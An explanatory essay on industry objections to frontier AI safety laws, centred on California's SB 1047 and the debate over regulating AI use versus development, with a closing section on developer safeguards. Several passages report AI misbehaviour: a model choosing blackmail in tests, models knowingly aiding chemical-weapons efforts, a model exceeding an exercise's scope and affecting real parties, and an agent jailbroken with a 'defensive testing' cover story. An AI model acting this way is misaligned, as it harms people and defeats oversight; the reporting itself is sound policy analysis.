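# Industry Objections to Frontier AI Safety Laws: Who Should Be Liable, and Are the Risks Speculative?

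## What are developers and deployers, and what is the dispute about?

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are meant to prevent harm on a very large scale, such as an epidemic started with an engineered virus or a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. These laws are a small part of AI legislation. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, on subjects including deepfakes and biased hiring software, of which almost 150 became law. Few AI bills on other subjects have met as much resistance from AI companies, their investors and some academic researchers as frontier safety bills have.

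Industry opponents of frontier AI safety laws often raise two objections. They argue that the law should target people who misuse AI rather than the companies that build general models, and that the catastrophes these laws aim to prevent are too speculative to justify binding rules.

### From training to use

Several organisations contribute to an AI model before anyone uses it. Suppose a model is built into a program that helps law firms review contracts. The *developer* is the organisation that trains the model. It gets chips from one supplier, computing power from another and text from many more. It then runs the text through a neural network and adjusts the weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer decides which data to use, how much computing power to use, what dangerous abilities to test for and which requests the model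 should refuse. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and legislators often define the category by the computing power used in training.

The developer then decides whether and how to release the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model *open-weight*. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

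The firm that builds the contract program is the *deployer*. It picks the model, writes its standing instructions, connects the clients' files, and decides who may log in and whether a lawyer checks the output. It may also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, perhaps on old contracts. The *user* is the paralegal, who decides what to ask and what to do with the answer. One organisation can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and deployer, because it trains models and runs ChatGPT on them. A single person can fine-tune, deploy and use an open-weight model at home, and can first try to train it to stop refusing requests.

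A legislature can step in at any of these points. *Ex ante* regulation applies before harm occurs and can require testing, a written safety plan, or reports to a regulator. *Ex post* liability is the duty to pay compensation afterwards. The two overlap in practice because, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. They see most value in *ex ante* regulation where harm is fast or irreversible, but it requires predicting harms, which is hard for a technology with so many applications.

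There are two main standards of liability. Under *negligence*, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a careful developer owes nothing even if its model helps someone commit a crime. Under *strict liability*, it pays whether or not it was careful.

### Two separate objections

The misuse objection is about who should be held responsible for harm. A general model has an enormous number of uses, most of them harmless, and its developer does not choose how people use it. Critics conclude that the law should punish whoever uses a model to build a weapon or launch an attack. The trade association NetChoice (2024) complained that California's 2024 bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), known as a16z, added that federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or mount large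 cyberattacks, so a special law for AI developers would add little protection.

The speculative-risk objection concerns whether there is a danger large enough to legislate against. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) quotes Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complaining of a focus on "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks". She counted misinformation, discrimination, sexual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs as demonstrable. She also thought the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to base legal requirements on.

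A person can accept one of these objections and reject the other. Someone who is sure that AI could help a terrorist make a virus may still think that criminal law and laboratory controls are the right answer, and that developers should be left alone. Someone else may find the virus scenario far-fetched and still want developers held responsible for everyday harms. Colorado's legislature did something close to this in 2024, when it required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, without appealing to catastrophic risks. Rebutting one objection therefore doesn't rebut the other, although opponents usually press both in the same letter.

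### California's SB 1047

Both objections took their present form during the debate over Senate Bill 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, circulated an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. A company that fine-tuned such a model would itself have become a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million.

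The bill was about "critical harm", which meant one of four things:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

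The drafters did not set a number for "mass casualties", though several later laws set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The drafters also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion is an early legal version of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information make possible.

Before training, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol with tests for critical harm. Before release, it would have had to assess the model and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm. It would also have had to undergo outside audits, send the state's Attorney General a yearly statement, and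 report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Only the Attorney General could have sued over these safety duties. The penalty would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the threshold. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the standard used in negligence law, a court would have weighed the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similar models. Any contract that shifted the developer's liability onto its customers would have been void.

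Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. An early draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* required the developer to consider, before training a model, whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability. The largest changes came in August 2024. Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, went through them one by one in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

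| Subject | Before August 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the developer | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Yearly declaration | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, no new criminal liability |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency and a nine-member board |
| Penalties for breach of the safety duties | Possible without any harm | Only after harm, or for an imminent threat to public safety |
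| Fine-tuning by others | No permanent floor on cost | No duties below 10 million dollars |

Together, the amendments moved the bill from ex ante enforcement (before harm occurs) towards ex post liability (after it occurs), but some opponents still objected. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) said the new version was clearer and more flexible but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct". Kohler reports that some supporters considered the result a watered-down compromise.

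### Who stood where

The companies that the bill would have bound disagreed about it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI (2024) stressed its support for federal regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a Meta executive who objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Elon Musk and his company xAI supported the bill, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which gives the supporters' side of the story. This split counts against a theory popular among opponents, that the bill was a plot by the largest AI companies to shut out competitors.

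Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the regulation premature in June 2024. On 21 August, after the legislature had adopted many of the company's proposed amendments, he wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years. It welcomed the prospect that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable downstream harm, but it did not want a regulator to give them detailed instructions before harm occurred, because the methods were still being researched.

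Among investors, a16z and the startup accelerator Y Combinator campaigned hardest against the bill. Trade associations joined them, as did Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress.

Academics were also divided over the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued that it would hinder open development and university research, and Andrew Ng and Meta's chief scientist Yann LeCun also opposed it. People in both camps had ties to the industry. Li had founded a startup with a16z's money, and Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety backed the bill, advised xAI. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, fits neither camp.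 He told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that he agreed with the aim of making developers more accountable, but that the drafters had overlooked models trained by public bodies, charities and groups of researchers.

### What both sides got wrong about the bill

The most alarming claim came in a letter from startups, organised by Y Combinator, which warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, correctly answered that perjury requires a knowingly false statement and that a wrong prediction is not one. A16z made a stronger objection. It argued that officers would have to swear to judgments about risks that nobody could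 measure, and that lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger. The August amendments removed the perjury clause, which ended the dispute.

Both sides made inaccurate claims about startups. Wiener wrote that the bill did not apply to them, but its test was the cost of a model, and it contained no exemption for young or small companies. Kohler calls Anthropic an "AI startup" and notes that the bill would have regulated it. A16z claimed that at least three existing models exceeded the threshold, but it had compared their entire training runs with the lower limit for fine-tuning. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations. A16z also argued that cheaper computing would soon bring many startups under the bill. Under the final text, cheaper computing would have the opposite effect, because the bill excluded any model that cost less than $100 million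 to train, regardless of how many operations the training took. The state agency could change the number of operations but not the dollar figure.

Opponents also warned that the bill would effectively ban open-weight models, because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's machines, and a16z read the summer draft as requiring them to. The final text passed by both chambers limited the shutdown requirement to training and to models and derivatives "controlled by the developer", so its wording did not impose such a ban. It still put pressure on open release, because a developer had to take reasonable care that altered copies did not enable a critical harm, and publishing the weights gives up most of the means of doing so.

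The same text limited developers' duties to critical harms that their models had caused or materially enabled. This undercuts an objection from a coalition of trade groups that remained opposed after the amendments. In a letter published by CCIA (2024), an association of technology companies, the coalition objected that developers would be liable for "any potential harm" from models built on theirs.

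Wiener made errors in the other direction. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". But even after amendments had narrowed the bill, an imminent threat to public safety was enough for a penalty, and a court could issue an order before any harm, a power that Anthropic listed among its remaining concerns. Wiener also described the bill's liability as much smaller than what tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, already imposed. The comparison is misleading because the bill added new duties to existing law without replacing any of it.

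He also told companies that moving away would not help, since the bill covered any developer doing business in California. The chapter on developers' duties did not say this. A16z concluded from the omission that developers could escape the bill by leaving the state, but the text did not say that either. Courts would have had to decide whether the bill applied to developers based outside California.

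### The veto

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly approved the amended version 49 to 15 on 28 August, and the Senate confirmed it 29 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He wrote that "[w]e cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and accepted that California might have to act alone. But he objected to the bill's scope, arguing that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He asked for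 rules based on firmer evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

This position combines a mild form of the misuse objection with an acceptance of the risk, which again suggests that who should be liable is a separate question from whether the risks are speculative. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the senator's office, includes his retort that the governor faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The retort has some merit, though the two complaints are compatible if one thinks size is the wrong measure. The alternative, a test based on the setting of deployment, has a harder problem. It suits a bank or a hospital, but as Astral Codex Ten objected, it does little about a terrorist group that fine-tunes published weights for its own use, because the deployer is then the criminal and will not file safety plans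 with the state.

Newsom convened a working group of experts on frontier models the same month. In 2025, Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it that September.

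## Why do critics want rules on the use of AI and not on its development?

Newsom complained that SB 1047 ignored the setting in which a model is used. Many opponents of frontier laws go further and hold that legislators should regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at a16z, wrote in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that governments "have long regulated technology based on how it's used, not how it's made". Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of the online course company Coursera, defended the same view on engineering grounds. He relied on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, who argue that safety is not a property of models.

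None of them sets out the whole argument in order. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Whether a general model does harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose and in what setting.
2. The developer cannot foresee or control all of those uses.
3. Existing law already punishes the harmful ones, such as fraud, hacking and murder, whatever tool the wrongdoer picks.
4. Duties on development weigh most on startups and on those who publish open-weight models.
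5. Such duties do not stop wrongdoers, who can turn to foreign models.
6. Therefore legislators should regulate harmful uses of AI and not its development.

The conclusion does not strictly follow from the five premises, because someone could accept them all and still want a few duties on developers if those duties prevented a large enough harm. How strongly each premise counts against such duties therefore matters as much as whether it is true.

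Critics mean different things by "regulating use." Perault mostly means having better-trained prosecutors enforce laws against fraud, discrimination and deception after someone breaks them. Ng also wants safe medical devices and fair underwriting software, which he asked for in a statement to the US Senate published by his investment firm, AI Fund. Regulators usually pursue those aims with rules that apply before a product reaches customers, so a hospital would find Ng's version much more demanding than Perault's.

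### Harm depends on context

Ng's best-known illustration is the electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb (*Blenders Versus Bombs*, 2024). Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. If the law made motor manufacturers pay for every harmful use, Ng argues, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful, and people would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs.

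Something similar might be true of AI. In Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model receives a request without information about the circumstances behind it. For example, even a model that refused to write anything false would still summarise real news stories accurately, and a propagandist could then add misleading context. This would be a significant loophole, since research they cite found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

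This premise also has support outside the industry. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, argues that even well-run tests of models are not enough on their own to prevent harm in a particular setting. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators consider the whole chain of risk in a given use, not just the AI system. Both support looking at more than the model, which is a weaker position than saying regulators should ignore the model.

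One weakness of the motor analogy is that a motor is useless until an engineer builds it into something, whereas anyone can type a question into a chatbot. The company that trained the model often sells the chatbot too. If ChatGPT is like a blender, a finished product with a motor inside, then a rule that covered only finished products would still bind OpenAI.

A more serious difficulty is that some dangers arise before anyone uses the model. The policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan make this point in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). During training, a model might acquire a tendency to deceive people, possibly including its users, who would generally be unable to detect it. A developer might also fail to vet its staff and suffer sabotage, or guard a powerful algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it. Rules for customers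 would not help with any of these problems. Ball is not an enthusiast for regulation, and wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* that AI was already overregulated in some important respects.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim to misuse, and allow exceptions even there. They think a model should refuse to make sexual images of children, because such images are harmful however they are used. They also listed non-consensual sexual images of adults as an exception, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person depicted consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that tradeoff worthwhile, but would not say the same of a model that refused to write emails.

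Developers can build safeguards into a model even though it lacks context, but the model will then also refuse some harmless work. How much it refuses varies a great deal from one harm to another. Cullen O'Keefe's reply to the essay, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

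### Developers cannot foresee every use

Ng wrote in Time in August 2024 that a computer manufacturer cannot guarantee that criminals won't use its machines to rob a bank. Anjney Midha, then a general partner at a16z, compared SB 1047 to holding carmakers liable for accidents in cars that their drivers had modified. He also argued in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) that a developer cannot prove a negative. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that no regulator can test what a system will do with a tool that does not exist yet.

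These are good arguments against a duty to guarantee safety, but they are much weaker against a duty to take reasonable care, which is what the final text of SB 1047 required. A developer can foresee that someone will ask a model for help with a pathogen, even if it cannot foresee every use. Ng published his article after the amendments and mentions some of them, but he still argues against a duty to guarantee safety.

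Unforeseeable uses also make it hard to write rules about use. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that legislators would have to identify the main risks of each application in advance, though most legislators are generalists with little time for the subject. If the future uses of AI are as open-ended as its developers say, a list of forbidden or risky uses will go out of date too. The Fortune commentary calls for continuous evaluation of how AI systems behave in the real world, rather than concluding that governments should leave them alone.

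In a January 2026 podcast episode, *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, one speaker gave a16z's counter-argument that a law on development must describe the system it covers, that nobody has a stable definition of AI, and that legislators can therefore specify only its use. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly agree, noting that o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. But they think a law should specify which companies it covers, for instance by their yearly spending on AI research, and then regulate how those companies train, test, guard and deploy their models.

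### Existing law already punishes the harm

Perault compares AI to a hammer. Courts convict murderers whatever weapon they use, and legislators do not write a separate code for making hammers. He makes the same point about the internet. In the 1990s Congress did not regulate its basic protocols, and the law dealt with people who used them illegally. Laws on fraud, civil rights and deceptive trade practices also apply to AI. He thinks enforcers lack capacity, so he suggests technical training for prosecutors and better coordination between agencies.

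The history is more mixed than he suggests. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American law imposes requirements on each medicine, while many requirements in banking and insurance depend on the characteristics of the firm. They attribute the difference to how quickly the products change and how much their safety depends on the firm's continuing conduct. On both counts, a frontier developer looks more like a bank than a hammer manufacturer.

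Ng's own examples of good regulation support the view that governments should target harmful applications, but they also cast doubt on the claim that existing law is enough. In Time, he praised the Defiance Act, a bill against non-consensual sexual deepfakes that the Senate had just passed unanimously, and the Federal Trade Commission's action against fake reviews. Both were new measures, which suggests that older laws had left gaps.

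A bigger problem is that punishment comes only after the harm, while a frontier safety law is meant to prevent it. Perault writes, correctly, that rules on development will not change whether a criminal is liable for fraud. But punishing an attacker does not undo an epidemic, and the threat of prison has little effect on one who expects to die or who works for a foreign government.

Events in 2026 made the case for acting before release more concrete. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how the White House intervened over the deployment of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose abilities appeared relevant to national security. The White House had no specific legal authority to block the model and no defined threshold for doing so, and Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". *Responsible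 Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the administration now regularly prevents frontier releases on criteria that it has not specified. The White House acted without waiting for someone to misuse the model, and the absence of a law on development left companies with less predictable rules, which a16z's startups would presumably dislike too.

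There is also a tension within a16z's position. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer", while Perault wanted courts to apply existing law to AI as they would to anything else. Existing negligence law might make a careless developer liable, in which case zero liability would require a special exemption.

### Duties burden startups and open-weight developers

Perault argues that startups, unlike large companies, cannot assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law. His colleague Guido Appenzeller, an investor, gives an example in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a conversation between the two. He says a typical company in the portfolio might have seven people, most of them with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law, and that writing an impact report would slow them down substantially.

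The obvious reply is to exempt small developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *Regulating the AI Frontier* that a threshold based on training compute does this automatically, because the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Appenzeller calls any such number "just a time bomb". By his figures, Nvidia's H100 chip performs about four quadrillion operations a second, a thousand times as many as a chip from ten years earlier. One H100 would need almost 800 years to perform 10^26 operations, but after another decade of the same growth, a single chip would need only nine or ten months. A limit that counts only operations therefore does become outdated, though SB 1047's cost test would have guarded against this.

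Appenzeller also objects to thresholds based on training cost. A startup that builds on someone else's open-weight model often cannot find out what the original training cost, and some of a16z's startups spend $100 million on training within their first year. He and Perault prefer a threshold based on revenue, such as the $500 million a year in California's SB 53, because a company with that much revenue can usually afford compliance staff. They mention one exception, a company with only tens of employees that reached an annual rate of $500 million after about 15 months of sales. But Appenzeller concedes that the rules would slow most companies of that size without putting them out of business.

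A revenue threshold removes most of the startup objection, except for startups that want to build frontier models themselves. A16z cares about those startups because it wants the frontier to include more than a handful of large companies. But if the danger comes from the model, a small team's dangerous model is no safer than a large company's. Exempting small teams would mean accepting some risk for the sake of competition, which may be reasonable but needs to be defended as a tradeoff.

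Rules on use also have compliance costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and corporate users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments wherever a system could materially affect someone's access to work, credit, insurance and other services. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example, and by their own description the bill exempted small businesses, but a larger employer would have faced the problem. A bill like HB 1709 would bind a large part of the economy, compared with perhaps five to ten American companies under a frontier law. This is a strong reply to the idea that regulating use is the lighter option, but it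 does not apply to Perault's preferred policy of just enforcing existing laws.

A threshold does not so easily answer the concern about open-weight models, because some of them are very large. Ng wrote in 2024 that there was no known defence against people who fine-tune a published model to remove its safety training. He concluded that liability would discourage open release, and therefore the academic research that finds flaws in models. His fear is plausible, but the lack of a defence is also a reason to apply rules before release, because a law that covered only later uses would apply when the developer could no longer do anything about them.

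### Wrongdoers can use foreign models

Appenzeller says that "bad guys don't tend to follow rules", and that if American companies cannot offer a model, people will get one from China or the French company Mistral. Foreign open-weight models have become very good. O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model with more than a trillion parameters, performs very close to the frontier and costs little to run. Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, argues that a country can regulate how its own residents apply AI, but that a global limit on development is far harder to verify than earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

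This premise weakens the duty to withhold or restrict a model more than any other duty. If people can download an equally capable foreign model for free, restricting the American one achieves little. If the foreign model is somewhat less capable, the restriction gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use that time. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that they may do too little, since export controls and restricted releases can draw money and political attention away from repairing vulnerable computer systems.

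Other duties still make sense despite this objection. A government that requires companies to report what their newest models can do learns something about what foreign models may soon do. Foreign competition also strengthens the case for requiring developers to protect their model weights and algorithms, because theft would improve the foreign models that critics worry about.

### Fraud and biological attack

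The argument for regulating use is strongest for fraud. Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment, and Narayanan and Kapoor found in small tests that language models write persuasive ones, tailored to the recipient. But the email may just say that a deadline is near and ask the reader to click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary emails too. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses are better defences, and engineers have been improving them for a couple of decades. Fraud is also a crime whoever drafted the message. A victim can sometimes recover the money, and investigators learn from one case how to prevent the next. Restricting the best American models would barely hinder criminals, because writing a convincing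 email does not take a frontier model.

Even so, a developer that hosts its own model can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal far more than a single email does. The argument that the developer lacks context is also weaker if an AI agent carries out the whole attack, from studying a victim's social media to taking over the victim's account and hiding the traces, because the agent then has most of the context.

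Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to someone who wants help producing and releasing a dangerous virus. They say that the information is easy to find online, and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most questions along the way would concern ordinary biology, so to guarantee that a model never helped, developers would have to make it refuse all bioengineering requests. The marginal risk is how much the model adds, and Narayanan and Kapoor criticised an early OpenAI study for testing only access to information and not access to a laboratory and equipment.

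The context premise therefore holds for biology too, at least in part, but much of the rest of the argument gives way:

| Premise | Phishing fraud | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harm depends on context | Holds: the email looks ordinary | Holds for most questions, less for the most specialised |
| Developers cannot foresee the use | Matters little, since they foresee it but cannot pick it out | Weak: legislators and developers name this danger explicitly |
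| Existing law is enough | Mostly holds: losses are limited and courts can order repayment | Weak: punishment comes after the deaths |
| Duties burden small developers | Holds: even small models can write the emails | Weaker, if only the most capable models give serious help |
| Wrongdoers can go abroad | Holds | Depends on how far foreign models lag behind |

Safeguards also differ in how many legitimate users they inconvenience. A model that refused to write emails would be useless to nearly everyone, while one that refused detailed questions about dangerous pathogens would inconvenience a much smaller group of researchers, whom a developer could in principle vet and exempt. A law need not require safeguards to work every time. Stopping even some of the people who might otherwise start an epidemic could be worth considerable inconvenience, whereas a filter that stopped some phishing emails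 would add little to the scanners already in place.

### What the critics accept

Despite its slogan, a16z supports at least one rule for developers. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes a national transparency standard for base models, the general models that others build on. Developers would disclose who built the model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, its intended uses, the types of input and output it handles, its languages and its licence terms. Less powerful models would be exempt, and no company would have to reveal trade secrets or weights. The firm compares this to a nutrition label. The list does not include dangerous capabilities or safety test results.

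Elsewhere, the roadmap does suggest that a federal office test models for abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and for the ability to evade human control. This is a considerable change from 2024, when Midha dismissed such concerns as largely science fiction. But the firm does not propose requiring developers to submit their models for testing or to delay a release because of the results. It also wants protections for children, including parental controls and protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts. Whoever provides the service, often the developer itself, would be responsible for these.

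The roadmap takes a milder position than Midha's call for zero liability. The firm writes that AI should not serve as a "liability shield", that states should remain free to decide tort claims, and that judges in negligence cases should take good-faith safeguards into account. A careless developer could still have to pay damages under this approach.

Ng cites Narayanan and Kapoor in support of his position, but they go further. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They want outside parties to lead the search for dangerous uses, because a developer that finds one it cannot prevent would have to admit to releasing the model knowingly, which gives it a reason not to look. They also think that developers, who profit from the good uses, have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of the bad ones, though they see no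 legal tool that would enforce this. So someone can hold that safety is not a model property and still support substantial duties for the companies that make models.

The remaining disagreement with a16z is partly about which government should act. In *Who Regulates AI?*, the firm argues that states should police harmful uses within their borders and Congress should set any rules on how companies build models, because otherwise one large state could set those rules for the whole country. Until Congress passes such rules, this division would leave development largely unregulated.

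## How much can a developer do to prevent misuse of its model?

The case for regulating use rests partly on the premise that developers cannot control what people do with a general model. A developer's control depends mainly on whether it has published the weights or still runs the model on its own servers.

A developer that hosts its model can detect misuse, but not always in time to prevent it, as an espionage campaign in 2025 showed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers got around the model's training to refuse by telling it that it was doing defensive security testing, and it then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic's monitoring detected the campaign that September, but only after the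 attackers had got into a small number of their targets.

### Training data and refusals

A developer can leave hazardous text out of the training data, so that the model never learns, for example, the specialised virology that a biological weapon requires. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small models. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information pasted into a request. Filtering also deprives legitimate virologists of a knowledgeable assistant. It suits biology much better than hacking, because a model needs the same bug-finding skill to fix software as to attack it.

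Training data, which customers cannot correct, affects how a model behaves as well as what it knows. Anthropic believes that Claude chose blackmail in some tests originally because of internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests and check the results before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers tests of how the models behave around violations of the company's usage policy. Refusals stop people who ask plainly, but they are less dependable against someone with a good cover story, as the espionage campaign showed, and may not carry over to new ways of using a model. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse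 when they operated a computer through its graphical interface. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company's finding that the models had knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons "in small ways".

### Filters and account monitoring

A filter is a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It can stop misuse when the model itself fails to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, reports that filters reduced the success rate of a set of machine-written attempts to trick the model from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. With filters, refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took about 24 percent more computing power.

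That burden on honest users is small because the filters covered a narrow subject. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and expected them to block only a very narrow set of topics. A strict filter on hacking would block far more legitimate work, because many people need help with computer security and a defender testing a network asks for much the same things as an attacker.

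Monitoring accounts gives a developer some of the context that a single request lacks. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) describes cases of abuse between December 2025 and August 2026. The company sees a greater risk in AI increasing the speed and scale of whole attacks than in AI writing exploits. This strengthens the case for reviewing whole accounts as well as single messages.

Monitoring requires a company to scan its customers' conversations, which is awkward for a law firm or a hospital. It also tends to find abuse after some of it has happened, and an attacker who loses one account can open another or switch to a different model. No one can calculate a detection rate from reports like Anthropic's, because they describe only the abusers the company caught.

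### Tiered access: Fable and Mythos

If a request doesn't reveal whether a person is a defender or an attacker, the developer can find out who the person is. Anthropic built its product line around this idea. According to the news summary *Anthropic's new model went rogue in testing*, the company first restricted an early model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small set of vetted technology and cybersecurity partners. Anthropic had reported that the model could independently find critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

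Anthropic later split access to one underlying model between two products, which it described in its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, which a student who wants help with an essay would never notice. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, so a security company has a way to do legitimate work that Fable would block.

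This arrangement responds fairly directly to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model lacks context, because the company selling access can ask users for the context the model lacks. It burdens legitimate users who are hard to vet, such as independent researchers, small charities that run their own servers, and people in countries where the developer cannot check credentials.

A developer that has not prepared may know little about its customers. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

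Vetting customers also helps only when the customer is the source of the danger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, is about as trustworthy a customer as a developer could find. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access enabled and the cyber safeguards used on Fable 5 switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

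### Withholding a model

The bluntest way to prevent misuse is not to release the model. Customers then can't misuse it, but honest users lose its benefits, and defenders lose a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic giving some models to selected partners first, slowing the release of others, and pausing some training. Neither company stopped development. A withheld model still runs inside the company that trained it, which mattered a great deal at OpenAI in July 2026.

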